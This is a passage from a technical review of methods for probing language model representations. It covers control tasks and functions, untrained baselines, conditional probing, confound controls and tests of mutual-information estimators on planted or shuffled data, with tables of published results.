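*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the online code, citing evidence that it gives much tighter estimates than the variational code. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because the results of ordinary probing depend heavily on hyperparameters. The evidence partly supports this reasoning. Description length separated ELMo's layers more clearly than accuracy did, and changing the probe's depth or width never changed the layers' order on the real task. But the code is computed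 from the losses of ordinary probes, so researchers still need to try several learning rates and weight decays.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes a time-series model using continual updates with replayed examples, and adds a control task. By its criterion, a good probe shortens the code on the real task but does no better than the uniform code on the control. The fairness of this test depends on the control task. With Voita and Titov's random tags as the control, all ten architectures would fail, because the probes could memorise the tags and produced online codes 5 to 19 times shorter than the uniform code.

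## Controls that separate the representation from the probe

An estimate of the information in a representation depends on how much information is available there and how much of it the probe misses. To separate the two, researchers often train a second probe under a control condition and subtract one result from the other. The control can change either the input or the labels while keeping the other fixed. Subtraction removes only the error that the two probes share.

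### What a control function cancels

As their control function $c$, Pimentel and colleagues replaced each word's BERT vector with its fastText vector, which removes everything the rest of the sentence reveals. The true *gain* is the mutual information lost in the replacement:

$$G = I(R;Y) - I(c(R);Y) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R).$$

It can't be negative, because processing a representation never adds mutual information. To estimate it, they trained one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$, and subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. Each cross-entropy is the conditional entropy plus the bits that the probe misses, which we can write as $\mathrm{KL}_R$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{c}$:

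$$\hat{G} = \big[H(Y \mid c(R)) + \mathrm{KL}_{c}\big] - \big[H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}_R\big] = G - (\mathrm{KL}_R - \mathrm{KL}_{c}).$$

Subtracting one probe's information estimate from the other's cancels the label entropy, along with any error in estimating it. If both probes are tested on the same words, some of the sampling noise cancels too. But the probes' errors cancel only if both estimates fall short of the true information by the same number of bits. So although each estimate is a lower bound on average, their difference can be too high or too low.

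Suppose the label has 0.20 bits of uncertainty left given $R$ and 0.30 bits given $c(R)$, so the true gain is 0.10 bits. If the probes overestimate these uncertainties by 0.05 and 0.03 bits, respectively, the estimated gain is 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08 bits. Suppose instead that the researcher reuses a learning rate that suits $R$ but makes the control probe overestimate by 0.25 bits. The estimated gain rises to 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 bits, three times the true value.

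Researchers should therefore tune the two probes separately, with the same search budget, to make both errors as small as possible. Pimentel and colleagues did this with random searches. If the target is usable information, both probes should still come from the same family, because usable information is defined relative to a probe family.

### Negative gains in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues' part-of-speech results show how large the remaining error can be. They used two controls, fastText vectors and a new vector for each word that they trained along with the probe. All results except the word counts are in bits:

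| Language | Training words | BERT cross-entropy | fastText cross-entropy | Gain over fastText | Gain over new word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
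| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Six of the estimated gains over fastText are negative, although Telugu's rounds to zero at two decimal places. The true gain can't be negative, so these estimates reflect the probes' errors. The largest shortfall is 0.13 bits, in Turkish. The Tamil figure of −0.11 is less certain because it comes from only 1,988 test words.

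The positive gains contain the same kind of error, but the table doesn't show its size or direction. The gains can be partly checked, because the true gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by counting tags in the corpora, and got 0.26 bits for English and 0.14 for Korean. The English gain of 0.16 is below its limit, but the Korean gain of 0.27 is almost twice its limit. The counts underestimate the uncertainty for rare words, so the Korean limit may be too low. The fastText probe may also have missed more information than the BERT probe, which would inflate the gain.

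The two controls should give the same true gain, because both kinds of vector identify the word and nothing else. But the estimates for Turkish are −0.13 bits with fastText vectors and +0.52 bits with new word vectors. A probe with new word vectors can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data, so it misses far more than the fastText probe. Anyone who used only this weaker control would conclude that context adds a lot of information in every language.

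When the label was the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, all eleven gains over fastText were positive, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. This makes sense because grammatical relations depend more on context than parts of speech do. But the Turkish gain is smaller than the error evident in the Turkish part-of-speech results.

### The error of a control task

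A control task changes the labels instead of the input. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that it has nearly the same error as a control function if both use cross-entropy. Let $C$ be the random label, and let $\mathrm{KL}_C$ be the bits missed by the probe that predicts it. The control probe's cross-entropy minus the real probe's is

$$I(R;Y) - (\mathrm{KL}_R - \mathrm{KL}_C) + \big[H(C) - H(Y)\big] - I(R;C).$$

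They assume ideal randomisation, meaning that the random labels are independent of the representation. Then $I(R;C)$ is zero, and the difference between the two entropies is a constant that doesn't depend on the probe. Apart from this constant, the error is again a difference between two KL divergences.

To complete the argument, they assume that an ideal control function also removes all information about the label, and that both methods use the same hyperparameters on the real task. The real probe's error is then the same in both methods. The only other errors are those each control probe makes in learning the overall label frequencies, which are all it can learn.

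The algebra is correct, but ideal randomisation would make the control nearly useless for choosing a probe. If the labels are unpredictable, every well-trained control probe has a loss close to $H(C)$. Subtracting the real loss from this near-constant ranks the configurations by their real loss, which Zhu and Rudzicz advise against relying on. The main exceptions would be configurations that overfit the random labels, which would look better than they should because their control losses are higher.

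The original controls also don't satisfy the assumption. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, any representation that identifies the word also determines its control tag, so $I(R;C)$ equals $H(C)$ and the control loss comes entirely from the probe's failure to memorise the tags. If two probes each have a loss of 0.2 bits on the real task and control losses of 1 and 3 bits, the gaps between their control and real losses are 0.8 and 2.8 bits, even though their information estimates are identical. FastText vectors break the corresponding assumption for control functions, since a word's identity usually reveals a lot about its part of speech.

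For a control task, the real and control probes should use the same hyperparameters, because the aim is to measure how much a particular probe, trained in a particular way, can memorise. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) also stops the control probe after the same number of updates as the real one. This shows only what the probe can memorise in that many updates. Hewitt and Liang found that real parts of speech take fewer examples to learn than random tags, so a short training run could make a probe look more selective than its architecture is. To show that an architecture can't memorise the tags, a researcher would have to tune the control probe separately and still find low accuracy.

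### A control that reverses two layers

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers shows how much a control can change a conclusion. The untrained network in the table applies random layers to ELMo's trained word vectors. All the figures are for parts of speech, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points:

| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
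|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy with both probes, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. With the linear probe, accuracy on the control task falls from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2, while accuracy on the real task falls by only 0.6 points, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1 because it is closer to the word vectors. Layer 1's higher accuracy may then come from the probe using word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

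The reversal depends on the task and the probe. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was more accurate and more selective on layer 1 (89.7% accuracy and 6.7 points of selectivity) than on layer 2 (84.5% and 6.2 points).

Selectivity also changes how layer 2 compares with the untrained network. Layer 2 has barely higher accuracy than the untrained network with a linear probe, and lower accuracy with an MLP. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on layer 2 must still rely on something the network learned, because it has more difficulty identifying words than a probe on the untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that an unexpectedly low score is a reason to look for a better probe, and that the linear result shows only that the information is easier to extract from layer 2. Neither argument shows that layer 2 contains more information about parts of speech than layer 1, and testing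 that directly requires accounting for word identity on the real task.

### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks always give a word the same tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore favours one that is bad at memorising, although learning a language requires memorising many facts about words.

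Hewitt and Liang's advice is more moderate than this objection implies. They look for high accuracy and high selectivity together, and they accept that an MLP may be the better choice for dependency edges despite its low selectivity. The trade-off between accuracy and selectivity hardly matters for parts of speech, because a much narrower MLP was almost as accurate. It does matter for dependency edges, where adding weight decay to an MLP with one hidden layer raised selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 points but lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. A researcher who wants the tightest bound on mutual information has no reason to accept that loss of accuracy.

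### Random labels can be in the representation

Hewitt and Liang also say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this using a probe with no separate classifier. They trained a *prefix*, a set of vectors placed before the input, so that the language model GPT-2 would output the correct label as its next token. They compared this method with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

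| Probe | GPT-2, parts of speech | GPT-2, control | Random copy, parts of speech | Random copy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained network, the prefix has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points. On the random copy, it does barely better than always guessing the most common label, which would score 12.6% on parts of speech and 6.6% on the control task. For all three probes, control accuracy is much lower on the random copy than on the trained network. It should be similar on both if it measures only the probe's capacity, so Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy also depends on the representation.

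This supports the point about word identity, since a representation that makes words easy to identify makes random tags easier to learn. It also fits Hewitt and Liang's results, in which the same probe had different control accuracies on different layers. Selectivity can still help compare probes on one representation, but across representations it reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily word identity can be extracted.

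The results are weaker evidence that the prefix is a better probe. A prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising the weights damages the probe as well as the representation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise in a random network may stop the prefix from learning. They also trained every probe for only one epoch, which may not have been enough for the ordinary probes on the random copy.

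### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training made the label easier to predict, which random labels can't test. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules, for eleven chemical properties. Classification probes scored at chance on shuffled labels, so memorisation did not explain their high scores on the real labels. But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, linear probes explained 58.1% of the variance on the untrained network and 58.6% on the trained one.

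The chemical information was therefore available from the input and the architecture. A S and colleagues note that training clearly changed the network, since only the trained version generates high-scoring molecules, but these probes can't detect the change. They tested only one untrained network, so their comparison doesn't show how much probe scores vary between random initialisations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, addresses this by using 100 random networks. If $b$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

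$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the p-value can't be lower than about 0.01. For film-review sentiment, linear probes on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

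The sentiment result may also reflect the probe's settings. The test used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe had 900 training examples for 768-dimensional representations. A linear probe with little regularisation could overfit badly on so few examples, which could hide a real difference between the networks.

What a baseline measures depends on which parts of the network are randomised. To study how the language model Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone, and about 38% from the output of the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomising the word vectors too would have credited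 the later layers with geographical information that the trained word vectors already contained.

An untrained baseline makes little sense for estimating mutual information, because training doesn't change mutual information as long as each input has a unique representation. Any expected difference between the two networks' estimates then comes from information that the probes fail to extract. For usable information, the difference between the networks is what we want to measure, because it shows whether training put the label into a form that the probe family can use.

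The difference in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks can also depend on the amount of training data for the probe. Hewitt and Liang describe Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that the two kinds of network had almost the same part-of-speech accuracy, but that the trained ones did significantly better when the probes had fewer training examples. These results can both be correct because they were measured at different points on the loss-data curve, which plots the probe's loss against the size of its training set.

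When comparing a trained network with random ones, researchers should keep the probe's architecture and number of training examples the same, but tune its learning rate and regularisation separately for each network. Random representations can have a very different scale from trained ones, so shared settings could leave one probe undertrained. A p-value also requires the same tuning procedure for every network, because tuning only the trained network's probe would favour it in the comparison.

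### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's information about the label from the representation's can miss information that only the representation contains. Suppose the label records two independent fair coin flips. The baseline $B$ encodes only the first flip, and the representation $R$ encodes only the second. Each has 1 bit of information about the label, so the difference is zero, even though $R$ contains a bit that $B$ lacks.

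*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, measures what the representation adds to the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

One probe receives $B$ and $R$ joined into one vector. The other receives $B$ joined to zeros, so that both have the same input size. In the coin example, the first probe's loss can approach zero and the second's is 1 bit, so the conditional estimate is 1 bit. The same situation arises in language if a representation encodes only the parts of speech that a word's identity doesn't predict. That representation would do badly in a plain comparison because words whose part of speech isn't predictable this way are rare.

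Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to ELMo using linear probes, with its word vectors as the baseline. These are their results in bits:

| Label | Plain, layer 1 | Plain, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
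| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 still has more usable information about parts of speech than layer 2 after conditioning on the word vectors, but its lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.01 or 0.02. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that word identity exaggerates the difference between the layers, but layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't mean that it encodes parts of speech better.

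Conditional probing changed the conclusion for RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. In a plain comparison, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors remained available much deeper into the network, so the decline was mostly in information the word vectors already contained. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

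With linear probes, the true conditional information can't be negative, because the joint probe can set its weights on $R$ to zero. It also can't be lower than the plain difference, because the probe can set its weights on $B$ to zero instead. The sentiment estimates for layer 1 violate this second bound, with conditional information of 0.17 bits and a plain difference of 0.18 bits. The violation is tiny and could come from sampling noise or imperfect training, but it shows that conditional probing doesn't remove the learning gap.

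Both probes must come from the same family, since the definition uses a single $\mathcal{V}$. Their learning rates and regularisation should be tuned separately, because the joint probe has twice as many active inputs and can overfit more easily. With shared settings, that overfitting would make the representation appear to add less than it does. The method could also help with negative gains like those Pimentel and colleagues found, because a BERT probe that also received the fastText vector would not have had to learn to identify each word from the BERT vector.

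### Controls for a specific confound

Random word labels test whether a probe relies on word identity, but a probe can also rely on other features of a dataset. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to rule out that their probe relied on a token's position in a chain of reasoning. They asked two language models to solve problems step by step and saved the representation of every token the models generated. They then inserted each representation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the representation alone.

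Representations from early in the chain led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out a token's position, even if it learned nothing else. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to test this. The *origin control* gives every token at the same position one random label, so the probe can learn it only by identifying the position. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link with individual representations. These are the average AUROCs over 25 tasks:

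| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The representations contain information about position, but position explains little of the real probe's score. The real probe scored higher than the within-position control on every task with both models. The narrowest margin was 0.04, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real probe scored only 0.52.

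Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the weight penalty for the real probe and reused it for the controls. This is appropriate for the origin control, which measures what this particular probe can learn about position. The within-position control should have its own penalty, because it estimates the best score possible from position alone. A penalty that suits the real labels might let the control probe fit noise, which would lower its score and exaggerate the real probe's advantage. The average margins of 0.28 and 0.26 are probably too large for this to explain, but retuning the control's penalty would show whether they are.

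Another approach is to predict the label from position alone. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divides each chain into 50 intervals and trains a classifier whose only input is the interval a token is in. Probes on the representations outperform this classifier for every reasoning operation in all three models tested. The study also tests the probes separately on each fifth of the chain, and they still distinguish the operations. This second check needs no new probe, so there are no settings to match.

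The same idea works for other confounds. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shuffles labels for a model's reasoning strategy only among prompts with the same mathematical function and evaluation set, so the frequency of each strategy within these groups stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for authorship with classifiers that see only the text, using features such as word sequences, sentence length and punctuation. Baselines like these should be tuned separately because a weak baseline makes the representation look more informative than it is, as with the new word vectors in Turkish. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

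Probing two models with the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which prompts will derail a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. An identically configured probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never derailed. The small model's score shows that part of the signal comes from the prompts themselves, because the ones that derailed the large model were more ambiguous than the rest. But the same settings may suit one model's representations better than the other's, so the probes could account for part of the 14-point difference.

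A control can also remove too much. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe for types of reasoning fell from 100% accuracy to chance when the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response were removed from the representations. The original score therefore can't be trusted as evidence about reasoning. However, if each type of reasoning came from a different source, removing the source would also remove the label, and accuracy would fall to chance whatever else the representations contained. Only a dataset that includes several types of reasoning from the same source could separate the effect of reasoning type from the effect of source.

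## Testing the estimator where the answer is known

Every configuration in a grid can produce nearly the same wrong estimate. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) built pairs of images and pairs of sentence representations that shared exactly 2 bits of information. They estimated this information using networks of five depths, and the estimates were off by 0.27 to 0.31 bits at every depth. Lee and Rhee averaged the estimates over training, so early, poorly trained estimates may account for some of the error. Comparing the depths would not have revealed the error, which they could measure only because they had built the data to share a known amount of information.

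### Planting a known amount of information

A researcher can test a grid of probes in the same way:

1. Draw a balanced bit, which serves as the label $Y$.
2. Make a copy of the bit and flip the copy with probability 0.1.
3. Write the copy as +1 or −1 in one coordinate of a vector, and fill the other 767 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1.
4. Rotate the vector in a fixed random direction, so that every coordinate mixes the bit with noise.

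The rotated vector plays the part of the representation $R$. Someone who could undo the rotation would read the copy and be right about the label 90% of the time, so

$$I(R;Y) = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

The rotation doesn't affect this figure, because mutual information stays the same under any continuous one-to-one transformation, as Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues prove in *Beyond Normal* (2023). Lee and Rhee also flip bits to set the true value. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) tests estimators on a bit flipped with probability 0.11, for which the true mutual information is about 0.5 bits.

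Flipping the copy makes the test sensitive to overconfidence, because the best confidence is then 90% instead of 100%.

An ideal probe's loss has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits across examples, so the standard error of its mean loss over 10,000 test examples is about 0.01 bits. An estimate well above 0.55 bits therefore points to a mistake, such as training examples in the test set.

A linear probe can represent the ideal predictor here, so a low estimate from one must come from the learning gap. Without regularisation, the gap averages about $d/2n$ nats for $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 769 weights, the estimate should be about 0.525 bits with 100,000 examples and 0.47 with 10,000. Below roughly 3,000 examples, the probe can usually fit every training label, including those that disagree with the flipped copy. Early stopping or weight decay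 should then help, and the test shows how much of each to use at a given sample size.

Synthetic noise may be easier to ignore than the other contents of a real representation, so a more realistic test uses a real representation and a balanced property that a probe already predicts almost perfectly from it. The researcher flips 10% of the property's labels at random, which again leaves the representation with about 0.531 bits of information about the new labels.

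What the extra dimensions contain affects accuracy more than how many there are. When Lee and Rhee enlarged images of digits from 100 pixels to 10,000, which only repeated existing content, most methods still gave almost exactly the true value of 1 bit. When they placed unrelated photographs behind the digits, every method became less accurate as the photographs became more prominent. Czyż and colleagues found a similar problem with a popular nearest-neighbour estimator. When only two pairs of coordinates were related and the rest were noise, it recovered about 70% of the information with five dimensions per variable and 10% with 25.

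### Hiding the bit from the grid

The researcher can make the bit harder to find by spreading the flipped copy over $m$ coordinates. Each coordinate is randomly +1 or −1, but their product must equal the copy. With $m = 1$ this is the original test, and with $m = 2$ it is the exclusive-or example with noise. The mutual information is 0.531 bits for every $m$.

As in the exclusive-or example, a linear probe's best expected estimate is 0 bits for any $m$ above 1, because no single coordinate correlates with the label.

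An MLP with $m$ ReLU units in one hidden layer can compute the product from the sum of the $m$ coordinates. A 50-unit MLP can therefore come close to the ideal predictor for every $m$ up to 50, so if it fails at $m = 5$, the cause is training. Any four of the five coordinates carry no information about the label, so finding only some of the five doesn't improve the probe's predictions. Even without the rotation, 768 coordinates contain about 295,000 pairs, 75 million triples and 2 trillion sets of five. Gradient descent doesn't search these sets exhaustively, although an exhaustive search could identify the right five from around a hundred labelled examples.

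A researcher can find the grid's detection limit by raising $m$ until the best configuration misses most of the 0.531 bits. For instance, the grid might recover the bit from two coordinates but not from four. *AllotNet* (2026), which reviews tests with planted answers, notes that some planted structure is provably unrecoverable below a threshold, so a failure may be due to the problem rather than the grid. Even a grid that succeeds on this test could miss a label that a real network encodes in some other way.

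Some checks don't require knowing the exact answer. Information about an input can't increase from one layer to the next, but Lee and Rhee's estimates for the image classifier ResNet-50 were higher in later layers, so the estimates for the earlier layers must have been too low. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that existing estimators failed this check and a second one, which tests whether information from independent sources adds up. A probe's estimate for two independently planted bits should be 1.06 bits.

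### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels across examples makes the true information zero. The test should repeat the entire search, including the choice of the best configuration, because that choice can introduce selection bias. The held-out estimate should then be zero or slightly negative, apart from sampling error. For an unregularised linear probe with 769 weights and 10,000 training examples, the estimate averages about −0.06 bits, with a standard error of about 0.004 on 10,000 test examples.

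A clearly positive estimate from shuffled labels means something is wrong with the procedure. One possible mistake is using $\log_2 K$ as the entropy of a label with $K$ unbalanced classes. If a binary label takes one value 90% of the time, this mistake alone produces an estimate of 0.53 bits.

The test can miss other mistakes, such as including the same sentence in both the training and test sets. A probe can memorise that sentence's real label, but shuffling gives the two copies unrelated labels and hides the leak. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't replace this test, because each word has the same random tag in the training and test sets, so a probe can learn to predict it.

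In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) estimated the information one text gives about another as the difference in loss between a language model that saw the first text and one that did not. The estimate was 120.34 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.38 bits when the pairs were shuffled. For translations, shuffling reduced it from 54.72 to −2.64 bits. An error of 2 or 3 bits is small next to 120, but a probe for a one-bit label needs an estimate far closer to zero on shuffled pairs.

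### Rescaling the representation

Multiplying a representation by 0.01 changes neither its mutual information with the label nor its linear usable information, because a linear probe can multiply its weights by 100 to compensate. A weight penalty makes those larger weights expensive. Suppose a linear probe has found the planted bit, and training minimises the average loss plus $\lVert w \rVert^2/2Cn$, with $C = 1$ and 10,000 examples. Ignoring the noise coordinates, the results are:

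| Scale of the representation | Probability of chosen label | Information estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.528 |
| 0.01 | 58% | 0.167 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 0.002 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. The margin bound that Choi and colleagues proved gets looser for the same reason. If two layers differ in scale by a factor of 100, using the same penalty for both could cause most of the difference between their estimates.

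Standardising each coordinate undoes a change in the scale of individual coordinates, but not a stretch along a direction that mixes many of them. A more thorough test is to multiply the representation by several random invertible matrices and repeat the hyperparameter search for each one. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, they depend on the coordinates, usually because of the penalty or the learning rate.

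Cubing every coordinate is a non-linear transformation that preserves mutual information, which *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes as invariant to reparameterisation. But cubing can change what a linear probe can use, so a change in the estimate is an error only if the target is mutual information. Czyż and colleagues found that estimates often changed under such transformations, even with large samples.

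### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Planted data show whether a method works in general. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) developed a check for data whose true information is unknown. They estimate the information between two high-dimensional variables using a *critic*, a network that learns to score how well two values go together.

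They first estimate the information from the full dataset, then split the data into two equal parts and estimate it from each, and so on up to ten parts. They plot the average estimate against the number of parts, $\gamma$. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to $\gamma = 0$, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report its value there with an error bar.

To decide whether the line is straight enough, they fit a quadratic curve, $a_2\gamma^2 + a_1\gamma + a_0$. If $|a_2/a_1|$ exceeds 0.1, they drop the largest $\gamma$ and fit again. If the usable range shrinks to five parts or fewer, they report "estimation unreliable" instead of a number. They also check whether the line passes systematically above or below the points. This second check matters because another estimator passed the first but gave 1.14 bits when the true value was 4.

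In the best-known test, each variable had 500 dimensions and the true information was 4 bits. The procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits with 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits with 16,384. The estimate from the larger sample was further from the true value, which fell outside its error bar.

The result with 256 samples depends on the data having few underlying dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated all 500 dimensions of each variable from ten underlying ones. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 underlying dimensions, the critic recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying dimensions, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. Their formula for the minimum number of samples needed to detect any information gives about 1 for ten underlying dimensions, 550 for 100 and 18,000 for 500, and an accurate estimate needs more.

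The same procedure removes the learning gap from a linear probe's estimates, because that gap, $d/2n$ nats, is proportional to $\gamma$. With 100,000 training examples of the planted bit, the estimates would fall from 0.525 bits at $\gamma = 1$ to about 0.47 at $\gamma = 10$, and a line through them would reach 0.531 at $\gamma = 0$. If the bit were the product of two coordinates, the linear probe's estimates would also form a nearly straight line, but it would lead to 0 bits, because extrapolation doesn't remove the family gap.

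This happened in Abdelaleem and colleagues' own tests on two datasets with a spiral transformation and 1.47 bits of information. A critic with 16 units per hidden layer gave estimates of 1.00 and 0.92 bits, with error bars of about 0.06, and both passed the straightness check over the full range of $\gamma$. Critics with 256 units gave accurate estimates of 1.43 and 1.50 bits, but the check flagged the second as unreliable. They say the check identifies critics that are too small, but it failed to do so in these two cases. Comparing critics of different widths did reveal the problem.

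Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the held-out estimate peaks, then report the estimate from the training data at that point, because the held-out estimate tends to be too low. The reporting step needs changing for probes, because a probe's training loss gives no lower bound on mutual information. A researcher who wants a lower bound should extrapolate the held-out estimates and also report the held-out estimate from the full dataset.

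### How much data a comparison needs

A researcher who finds no difference between two probes may have too few test examples. Zhu and colleagues address this with a power analysis. *Power* is the probability that a statistical test will detect a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

Their procedure starts with a small pilot study that measures the accuracy of two probing configurations. They put half of the difference into a theoretical bound on how far a trained classifier can be from the best one, and solve for the number of training examples. They then check the answer by simulation. They repeatedly draw samples from the test data and apply McNemar's test, which compares how often only the first probe is right with how often only the second is. The share of significant results is the power. The pilot studies varied in size, so each comparison has a range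 of recommendations:

| Comparison | Task | Recommended training examples | Training examples with enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy | Detect swapped words | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and averaged word vectors | Past or present tense | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and 20-unit MLP, both on BERT | Detect swapped words | 801,472–7,757,460 | Not reached at 65,536 |

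The test set was always a quarter the size of the training set, so 1,024 training examples came with 256 test examples. Zhu and colleagues say the last comparison "collapses", meaning that the two probes are effectively the same and more data would be pointless, but a non-significant result doesn't show that two probes are equal. The observed differences were 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and a researcher would first have to decide whether differences that small matter.

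The recommended numbers of examples come from a bound that contains a counting error. A linear probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32 \times 769}$ possible settings, but Zhu and colleagues use $2^{32} \times 769$. Correcting this raises one recommendation from 22,263 examples to about 7.9 million, although 1,024 were enough in practice. The simulations are the useful part of the method because they don't depend on the bound.

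McNemar's test covers only accuracy. For information estimates, the equivalent test compares the two probes' losses on each test example. If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, detecting an average difference of 0.02 bits with a power of 0.8 takes about 4,900 independent test examples, and detecting 0.01 bits takes four times as many. A larger test set measures the existing probes more precisely, but adding training data changes the probes and can reverse their ranking.

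### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a realistic amount of data. Suppose a method turns $N$ samples into a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution and any $N$ of at least 50, that number is at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

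at least 96% of the time. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 34 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples.

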